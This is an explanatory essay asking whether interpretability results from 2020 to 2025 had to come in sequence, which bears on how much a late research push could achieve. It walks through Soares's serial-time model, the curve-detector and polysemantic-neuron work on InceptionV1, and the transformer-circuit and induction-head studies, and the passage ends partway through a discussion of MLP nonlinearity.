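# Did each step need the one before? Serial dependence in mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2025

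## What serial time means, and how to tell whether one result needed another

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand. Engineers choose a general design and training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The network then does its job without anyone knowing quite how. Between March 2020 and March 2025, the field's best-known line of research moved from networks that recognise images to networks that write text, and from labelling single units to drawing partial diagrams of how a language model reached a given answer.

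AI developers would like to have working interpretability tools before they build systems powerful enough to do great harm, which gives the research a deadline. A late push is a plan to replace years of work that nobody did earlier by using a great deal of money and labour shortly before that deadline. Its chance of success depends on whether the results from 2020 to 2025 had to come one after another or merely happened to.

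Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described the position as a race. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, written soon after the last of those results, he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, listed interpretability among the uses he proposed for that time.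 In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that a year or two of slowdown is far too little and that very low risk requires many years, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. The two men probably disagree partly about how much of the remaining work must be done in sequence. An extra year allows much more research if thousands of people or machines can work in parallel than if each step depends on the one before.

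### Soares's toy model

Serial time is the calendar time a piece of research needs no matter how many people work on it, because its parts must be done in order. Parallelizable work finishes sooner when more people or machines share it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave figures for both kinds of work in 2022.

Soares gave a hypothetical example in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also gives 900 person-years of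 correct work. The remaining 100 person-years come in four chunks of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten the time any of these chunks takes.

The four long chunks can run in parallel, so the shortest possible schedule is 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, four people can start on the long chunks immediately, everyone else has ample time for the other 900 person-years, and the work finishes a year early. Now suppose some research completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer, a trade Soares called "a death sentence". At the new deadline, year 24, each long chunk still needs another year of work. The field has completed 996 of its 1,000 person-years but still has no aligned AGI, and more people couldn't have helped because the years of work within each chunk must be done in sequence.

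How much a two-year loss matters depends on the deadline. With 40 years left, it does no harm, and with only 20, the long chunks were already out of reach. The model also assumes enough people for the shared work. Thirty-six researchers, each finishing five chunks in 25 years, would cover the 900 person-years, but 20 researchers would cover only 500, and in that case more money would help. Soares meant the figures as an illustration and said his real picture was more complicated.

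His chunks of research each take a long time on their own, but research can also be slow because one chunk can't start until another is finished. One reader restated the model with three parts, each taking at least five years and unable to start until the previous one was complete, for a minimum of fifteen years. The history of interpretability looks like a sequence of this kind.

Adding people does not necessarily shorten a chunk of work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives an economic explanation. Twice the workers and machines can make at least twice the goods by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, so the second team adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only as far as they can find different useful things to do and then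 fit the results together. Trammell's example is a robot factory where engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI experiments also have a "serial depth", because some computations must wait for the output of others. More computing power runs more experiments at once without shortening any of them.

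According to Trammell, the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once can rise as better tools for dividing and coordinating research appear. Amodei had made a roughly similar claim about interpretability when he urged researchers to join the field, arguing that recent work on circuits had opened many directions that could be pursued in parallel. Trammell admits that hardly anyone has studied how high the limit is in AI research.

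Soares offered a rule of thumb: research is easier to parallelize the closer it stays to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make observations at the same time. Research that has to form the right concepts is more serial. In the worst case, he thought, a generation of researchers must grow up with a half-baked framework before anyone has both the technical understanding and the fresh perspective to replace it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, had already guessed that "unfriendly" AI needs less serial depth of research than the friendly kind. Neither man measured serial dependence. Soares took his examples from work such as general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which led a reader to object that theory is unusually serial and engineering much less so.

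Interpretability includes both observational and conceptual work. Running a finished tool on a hundred networks is observation, and a hundred people can do it in parallel. Deciding what the meaningful parts of a network are, so that a tool has something to look for, is conceptual work. Soares's own clearest example of parallelizable work was many people studying how an artificial mind thinks, but he made it conditional on enough success with transparency tools, which requires earlier interpretability work.

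### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a large calculation made of small ones. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more number that training sets, and f is often just a rule that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. The output a is the neuron's activation. Weights stay the same once training ends, while activations change with every new picture or sentence. Neurons sit in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the activations of the layer before as its inputs.

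A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations for each input, and researchers treat that list as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in this space, which may correspond to one neuron or involve many. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. In Amodei's example from an image network, a car detector combines signals from active wheel detectors in the lower part of the car with other visual signals.

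Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. In each layer, attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and a block of ordinary neurons works on each position separately.

### Three kinds of dependence

"B built on A" can mean several things, and they have very different consequences for a late push.

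Component dependence means that the later result uses the earlier one as a premise or a working part. For example, a sourdough loaf needs a starter, which is a live culture of flour and water. A baker has to feed the starter for about a week before it will raise bread, and ten bakers could not do this ten times faster.

In motivating dependence, which is weaker, the earlier result gave people a reason to try something they could already have done. For example, a man tastes his neighbour's loaf and bakes his own the next morning, with flour and dried yeast he has had since spring. He uses nothing of his neighbour's, and he could have baked the bread in spring.

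An outside input is something a step needed that came from outside the field. The bakers need an oven, which no baker invented. Interpretability research needs trained models, computing power and software, most of which other people built for their own purposes.

One result can show all of these kinds of dependence at once, as most loaves of bread do. Only component dependence forces research to happen in sequence, and only if no other component would have worked (dried yeast also raises bread, in an hour or two). If the earlier result only motivated the later one, an earlier start or a larger field might have produced the later result sooner, perhaps by years. The motivation was still useful, because researchers could try hundreds of things at any moment, and a striking result helps them choose which one to spend a year on. A well-funded late push could make up for some of this missing guidance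 by trying many ideas at once, but only ideas that somebody has already thought of.

Dependence is harder to judge when the earlier paper contributed an idea rather than a tool. One workable test is whether someone without the idea could still describe the later method, carry it out and interpret its results. If they could, the idea was a motive, but if the later result would make no sense without it, the idea was a premise and therefore a component.

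The need for outside inputs complicates the case for starting early, because researchers cannot study a model that does not yet exist, however much money they have. Amodei argued this about alignment in general, saying that slowing AI in 2023 to study its dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument has less force for interpretability. He had earlier said that many parts of that research don't need huge computational resources, and a small network may contain the same kinds of structure as a large one. Whether it did has to be checked in each case.

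### What counts as evidence

The best evidence that a later paper needed an earlier result is what the later paper uses. A reader can look for the earlier result in the method's definitions, equations, code and data, and check whether the method could run without it. A citation alone is weak evidence of use, since authors also cite work to be polite, to place themselves in a tradition or to disagree. Credit for inspiration in an introduction suggests that the earlier paper motivated the later one, but doesn't show that the later method depends on its output.

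If a method existed before the result that supposedly made it possible, the method cannot have come from that result, though the problem it was applied to may have. Amodei describes the sparse autoencoder, a small network that Anthropic used to separate features, as an existing technique from signal processing, and adds that others found the same use for it in parallel. The technique therefore did not depend on earlier interpretability research, though something else in the work may have.

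Parallel discovery of that sort is evidence too, and sociologists have argued over it for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases in 1922. The familiar ones in *How common is independent discovery?* include the theory of natural selection, the lightbulb, with claimants in America, Britain and Russia, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at nearly the same time. The usual conclusion is that several people are likely to think of an invention once it lies close to existing knowledge. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton argued more carefully that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. His first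 condition covers components and outside inputs, and his second covers motives.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiple discoveries in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if the papers independently displaced the same older reference, meaning that later authors cited them instead of it. They concluded that breakthroughs are typically made independently more than once. The number of discoverers per breakthrough had a longer tail than the Poisson distribution Merton had expected, which describes independent rare events. Displacing the same reference is only a proxy for making the same discovery, and an average over all of science cannot settle any one case. Still, the finding makes it unwise to assume that a result had only one possible author.

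When three groups publish the same result within a few months of each other, it shows that none of them needed the other two. They may still all have needed the same earlier work, so it also helps to look for what they had in common, such as an interpretability paper they had all read the year before or a newly released model.

A usable idea may also go unused for years. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) studied papers that attract little notice for decades and then become influential. Its main example is the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics. Most papers collect citations fastest within a few years and then fade. How rare the exceptions are depends on the definition. The magazine Works in Progress reports one estimate of about 0.01 percent of papers a year, based on somewhat arbitrary thresholds.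 It also reports a later study of more than 22 million papers, which found a continuous range of delay with no clear boundary.

When a paper goes largely unnoticed for years before being taken up, its idea was available all that time, but people may not have been able to use it. In one of the most extreme cases, a 1958 paper on preparing graphitic oxide became important when others wanted the compound for making graphene. A ten-year gap between a method and its application may therefore mean that nobody thought of the application, for lack of a motive, or that an outside input had not arrived. To decide which, one looks at what changed just before the idea was taken up.

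Publication order alone doesn't show that one result needed another. Two papers published a year apart may come from projects that began in the same month, and the later one might have turned out the same without the earlier one. Histories of a field hide this, because telling events in order makes it sound as if each caused the next. Amodei's short history of interpretability runs in a single line from image models to language models, then to the discovery that most neurons mix many concepts, then to sparse autoencoders and circuits. He warns that his personal experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has coloured it.

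## Circuits in image models, 2020

On 10 March 2020 the online journal Distill published *Zoom In*, an essay by Chris Olah and five colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. Most interpretability research at the time aimed for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead asked what researchers would find if they seriously studied single neurons, and even single weights, and spent thousands of hours tracing how they connect. The essay was the first in a series of short articles known as the Circuits thread.

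Nearly all the examples came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 2014 network with about 10,000 neurons that sorts photographs into categories, including many breeds of dog. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to a vertical line therefore responds to one anywhere in the image, and researchers need to study it only once.

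### Three claims

Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions in activation space, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously understand through study. The third, which the essay calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained for different tasks.

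"Zoom In" described its three claims as speculative and acknowledged that others had already suggested versions of the first and third. It modeled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. "Zoom In" defined features as directions but mostly studied individual neurons, which are the easiest directions to find.

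Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Some thought that image networks responded mainly to texture or other local patterns, and that researchers had misinterpreted the neurons that seemed to detect objects. Nearly everyone accepted that early layers contain edge detectors, but detectors for ears or faces were controversial. The team used curve detectors as a test case because they fell between the two.

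"Zoom In" offered only anecdotal evidence for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks. The evidence was that curve detectors and a few other simple features had appeared in several image networks, some of them trained on pictures of places instead of the usual objects and animals. If the pattern holds more widely, a catalogue of features made on one network will help researchers study the next. If it doesn't, according to the paper, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

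### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern how the neurons respond to images, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments behind those four.

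The first argument uses feature visualization, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels slightly to increase a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons the result was always a curve, even when the team also optimized for variety among the pictures. Everything in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the method shows what causes the neuron to fire, while a collection of photographs shows only what correlates with its firing.

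The second argument uses real photographs. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The strongest activations reliably came from curves. However, the neuron usually fires weakly when it fires at all, and many images that produced weak activations had no curve he could see. When the team weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent.

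"Curve Detectors" attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. There was some support for this, because a visualization of what had caused the weak activations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The paper does not measure how much of the rest the missed curves explain.

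For the third argument, the team drew artificial curves and varied their radius, orientation and colour. The best curves activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, while straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects. The neurons were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

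The fourth argument is that the neurons work as a family. When the team rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its activation faded as the next one's rose. Together the ten neurons spanned the full circle, though unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations.

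### Reading the weights

The remaining three arguments come from the connections between neurons. In a fully connected layer, one weight links an earlier neuron to a later one. In this part of InceptionV1 the link is a 5×5 grid of weights, because the later neuron takes in the earlier neuron's activation at 25 neighbouring positions in the image. The earlier neuron contributes

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₅a₂₅

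to the later neuron's sum, where a₁ is its activation at the first position, w₁ is the weight for that position, and so on.

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that the grid of weights linking one of these to a full curve detector with the same orientation has positive values along a curve and zero or slightly negative values around it. The full detector's sum is therefore high when the simpler detector fires at each point along that curve. When the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the sum. Across the family, the pattern of weights rotates with the curve that each neuron detects.

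The grids simplify the real network slightly. InceptionV1 makes each of these connections in two steps, and sets negative values to zero between them. The grids show the two steps multiplied together, ignoring the change to negative values.

The fifth argument is that people can read a method for detecting curves from the weights. The sixth is that the next layer uses the curve detectors where one would expect, in detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The seventh is that the team could build curve detectors by hand. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, starting from raw pixels. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that these handmade neurons responded to artificial curves in roughly the same way as the originals across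 a range of sizes and orientations.

The handmade version is the best of the seven arguments. Someone who has misread a neuron can still describe it persuasively, but is unlikely to build a working copy from that description. But the copy does not show that the original neurons do nothing else, and Olah and colleagues admitted that the real circuit has many smaller weights whose purpose they didn't know.

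The team also found a family of fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons help to find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that the team would not have expected such a feature in advance, whereas one might expect any image network to detect curves. They found it by going through the early layers systematically.

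### How much work it took

Cammarata and colleagues first thought they would need a week to understand the curve family, but they spent months on it. By his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in the early layers.

Most neurons received far less attention than the curve detectors. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families and said that many had received only a few minutes of study. A few minutes may often be enough for a rough label. *Curve Detectors* reports that the basics of the curve neurons were clear at first glance, and that the months of work went into checking and detail.

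Much of this work could have gone faster with more people, because every researcher can open an identical copy of the network, and one can study fur detectors while another studies curves. About twenty people were active in the project's open online channel in 2020, and about ten researchers were working on circuits. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that having 1,000 people audit networks systematically didn't seem "entirely crazy".

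Some of the work had to happen in order because, as Olah said in his talk, nobody can understand a weight without first understanding the neurons at both ends of it. A rough label takes minutes, so labeling the neurons first probably added little calendar time when they had a single clear meaning.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Many neurons had no single meaning. One neuron in a later layer, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared some subtle property, but feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

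Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read. If a neuron that responds only to wheels has a positive weight to a neuron that responds only to cars, the weight clearly means that wheels count as evidence for a car. But if each neuron has five unrelated meanings, a single weight covers all 5 × 5 = 25 pairings of their meanings. If the first neuron's activation is 3 and the weight is 2, it adds 6 to the second neuron's sum whether a cat or a car caused the activation. Some pairings may matter to the network's answer and others may be accidental side effects, but because they share a weight, nobody can consider them one at a time.

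The essay also suggested why such neurons exist. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars quite cleanly, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, which suggests that the mixing is useful. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, and thought it let a network represent more features than it has neurons. A car and a dog seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them. A note in the essay gave the geometric reason, which Olah and other colleagues developed into a mathematical theory in 2022.

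"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and proposed two remedies, both of which later researchers tried. One was "unfolding" a trained network, so that each polysemantic neuron becomes several pure features. The other was training networks without polysemantic neurons. The essay did not explain how to do either, though it pointed to existing research on separating the factors that a network's representation mixes together.

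Olah also asked in his talk whether some features stay hidden because each is only ever a small part of many neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found several such features by training sparse autoencoders on the same network. Some were curve detectors that filled gaps in the original family. One of the double curve neurons separated mainly into two ordinary curve detectors, along with a double one that shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at once. Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered examples rather than a systematic survey. Even so, the missing curve detectors had been in the network all along, and Olah's team had noticed the gaps but lacked a way to find features that did not line up with neurons.

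### What the work needed

The circuits research used feature visualization throughout, both as evidence about individual neurons and as a way to name them. A picture of a car is easier to remember than "mixed4c:447", so the team used such pictures as labels in circuit diagrams.

The idea of feature visualization dates from 2009, but at first it worked poorly. A program that changes pixels freely tends to produce a noisy image that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Researchers spent years finding ways to prevent this. Some penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, while others shifted or rotated the picture slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survived the movement built up. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compared these methods and published pictures for neurons throughout InceptionV1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*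 (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced the release of Lucid, free software for making similar pictures.

Feature visualization was therefore part of the circuits work, though it had a partial substitute. Olah said in the interview that researchers could instead collect the photographs that make a neuron fire. This is less reliable because many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve neuron show clocks, and someone who had only the photographs might have called it a clock detector.

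Earlier studies of single neurons mainly motivated the circuits work. Between 2013 and 2017, several groups reported neurons or directions that seemed to track meaningful things in text and images, and the figures in one 2013 paper contained hints of curve detectors. These results made it more plausible that a neuron-by-neuron search would find something, but the circuits method did not use them. The team borrowed some of its tests from neuroscience, such as drawing artificial stimuli and measuring how a neuron's response changes with orientation.

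The main thing the circuits work needed from outside the field was a trained image network, and InceptionV1 had existed since 2014. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, after working on interpretability on and off for several years. He told 80,000 Hours that he had first tried other approaches, including one based on topology that worked only for trivial networks. He then settled on the "almost stupidly simple approach" of working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect. The four years between InceptionV1 and this work went partly into improving the pictures of what neurons respond to and partly into finding out that the simple approach was worth trying.

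The problem of polysemantic neurons was also older than the essay. In November 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed the same neuron, 4e:55, responding to cats, foxes and cars. It concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" and acknowledged almost no understanding of how to choose better directions. More than two years later, *Zoom In* named the problem and suggested a likely cause and two possible solutions, but still offered no method.

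### From images to language

The Circuits thread gave later researchers a demanding standard of evidence. Olah and colleagues argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, which makes the explanation falsifiable. In one test from Olah's talk, the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, and the network began to misclassify animals that faced that way. Researchers can apply this kind of test to any network whose weights they can edit.

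The tools were harder to transfer. Feature visualization works by changing pixels a little at a time, but words can't be changed gradually. Transformers also move information between positions by attention, which has no equivalent in InceptionV1. Language models were also much larger than the circuits researchers had studied. In 2021 Olah put the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. Even that circuit was manageable largely because the curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, which cut the work about fifty-fold. By then Olah had left OpenAI with several colleagues to help start Anthropic, a company that planned to study the safety of large models.

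## Circuits in transformers, 2021 to 2022

At Anthropic, Olah's group began with language models far smaller than any in commercial use. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that normally follow attention. The team left out the MLP layers partly because attention raised problems that InceptionV1 had not, and partly because they had made much less progress with the neurons. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), by comparison, has 96 layers and both kinds of block.

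### A running sum

The list of numbers, or vector, that a transformer keeps for each token starts as the token's embedding, which training sets for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream. If the embedding is x₀ and two layers add h₁ and h₂, the final vector is

x₂ = x₀ + h₁ + h₂

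To predict the next token, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results, so

W_U x₂ = W_U x₀ + W_U h₁ + W_U h₂

The score for any word is therefore the sum of a contribution from the embedding and one from each layer. Real transformers also rescale the vector whenever a layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues leave this rescaling out of their analysis because most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

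A late layer can use whatever an early layer added, no matter how many layers are between them. Multiplying the early layer's output weights by the late layer's input weights shows how strongly the two connect.

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector need not mean anything, because someone could rotate the whole vector space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The stream is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have added to it as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore mostly studied the weights that write to and read from the stream rather than the stream itself.

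### Where to look and what to copy

Each attention layer is made up of units called heads, and most of the toy models had twelve per layer. In the usual description, a head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to make a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including i. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the stream at token i.

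Elhage and colleagues multiplied the four matrices together in pairs:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The QK matrix determines how much the head attends to each token, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from those tokens. Using the multiplied matrices gives the same output, but they are much larger than the originals and too slow for running a model in practice. The two roles are also separable. If a researcher records the attention weights on one run and holds them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the input tokens.

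### One term for each path

An attention-only transformer can be expanded into a sum of paths, just as (1 + a)(1 + b) expands into 1 + a + b + ab. For a model with two layers of one head each, 1 stands for the residual stream passing a layer unchanged, and a and b stand for what the two heads add. The four terms are the paths from input to output that go through neither head, the first alone, the second alone, and both in turn. Once the attention weights are fixed, each path is a product of matrices that a researcher can examine separately.

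A transformer with no layers has only the direct path, so it can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, each head adds three-token patterns, in which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely. For example, a head may learn "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix links "in" and "at" back to "keep", while its OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". But what the OV matrix copies doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also raise the chances of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs by reading the weights.

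With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries (50,000 × 50,000). The team thought they understood a one-layer model the way one can understand a giant linear regression, knowing fully how it works even though it is far too big for anyone to hold in their head.

### An induction head, step by step

Suppose a text reads "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", and each word is one token. A good guess for the next word is "Dursley". In general, after A B … A, the model should predict B.

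A one-layer model can't follow this rule for arbitrary words. To copy "Dursley", the head at word 4 has to attend to word 2, but the attention score between them depends only on their two vectors, and the vector at word 2 doesn't record that "Mrs" came before it. Matching "Mrs" with "Mrs" would make the head attend to word 1 and copy "Mrs" instead. The model could also learn that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs", but that wouldn't help with a name that didn't appear in the training data.

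Two heads in successive layers can do it. In the first layer, a "previous token head" looks from each word to the one before and copies that word's identity into a spare part of the vector:

| Word | Own identity | Copied from the word before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs |
| 3 | saw | Dursley |
| 4 | Mrs | saw |

In the second layer, the induction head makes its keys from the last column and its queries from the middle one. The query at word 4 is "Mrs", and only the key at word 2 matches it. If word 2 scores 5 and the other three words score 0, softmax gives word 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. The OV matrix then copies the identity of word 2 and raises the logit for "Dursley".

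Elhage and colleagues called this K-composition, because one head's output goes into another head's keys. They tested their account of induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the account, since the matrices that should match a token with itself, or copy it, had mostly positive eigenvalues, as such matrices tend to.

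The first published version made the circuit look a little too simple. The team later found a bug in the software behind one diagram, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### From toy models to 13 billion parameters

The follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), examined whether induction heads also matter in realistic models. It covered 34 transformers at many points during training. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without, and the six larger ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

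"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied in-context learning, which here means that a model predicts better as it reads further into a text. The paper measured this by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before then, loss fell by less than 0.15 between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context. Afterwards it fell by about 0.4, which means that the model gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve had a bump there. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context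 learning.

Individual predictions also changed as expected. After the jump, a model reading the opening of Harry Potter was better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it reappeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the team also intervened. In one experiment they mixed some of each token's key into the key of the next token:

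new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) tested its account of the mechanism by changing the architecture so that each attention head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, in a proportion learned separately for each head. With this change, the key at "Dursley" can include "Mrs" even in a one-layer model. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers used it to design the change and it predicted the result.

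They also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, and measured the effect on in-context learning. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing these heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the team considered this only suggestive evidence that they were the main mechanism, because attention and MLP layers can produce the ability together.

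Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from the large models, and they rated the evidence there that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training, compared with 200 for each small one. The jump in in-context learning during training might also mark the point at which models become able to combine heads in general, with induction heads as one of several results. The measure of in-context learning is also narrow. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters scored about the same after the jump, which suggests that the measure misses much of what made GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples so striking.

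The large models did contain heads that passed the test on repeated random tokens, and some did more than literal copying. One helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. But a head may pass the test using a different mechanism. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the team saw signs of induction heads that copied and shifted a token's position. Their own models could not do this because their residual stream contained no position information.

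Olsson and colleagues published two replications alongside the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced heads in a two-layer model with simple written rules. A rule that always attends to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the performance lost when he removed the previous token head. For the induction head, a matching rule recovered about 65 percent, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. As with the handmade curve detectors, the explanation was good enough to build a replacement from, though about a quarter of the induction head's contribution to performance was still missing. Tom Lieberum, a master's student, found likely induction heads in public models including GPT-2.

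Evidence on large models was missing mostly because of the compute required. A full set of removals takes about 10,000 times as much compute when a model has 1,000 times as many parameters. However, the removals can all run at the same time, so more computers could have filled this gap without adding much calendar time. Some of the remaining questions were harder to parallelize. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how these heads form, still said that relatively little was known about why they appear so suddenly, or why a model has more than one.

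### Where the algebra stopped

The expansion into paths works because everything in an attention-only model is linear once the attention weights are fixed. MLP layers are not linear, so no fixed share of a neuron's output belongs to any one path. Suppose a neuron turns negative sums into zero, and one path adds 3 to its sum while another subtracts 2. Separately, the paths would produce outputs of 3 and 0, but together they produce 1.

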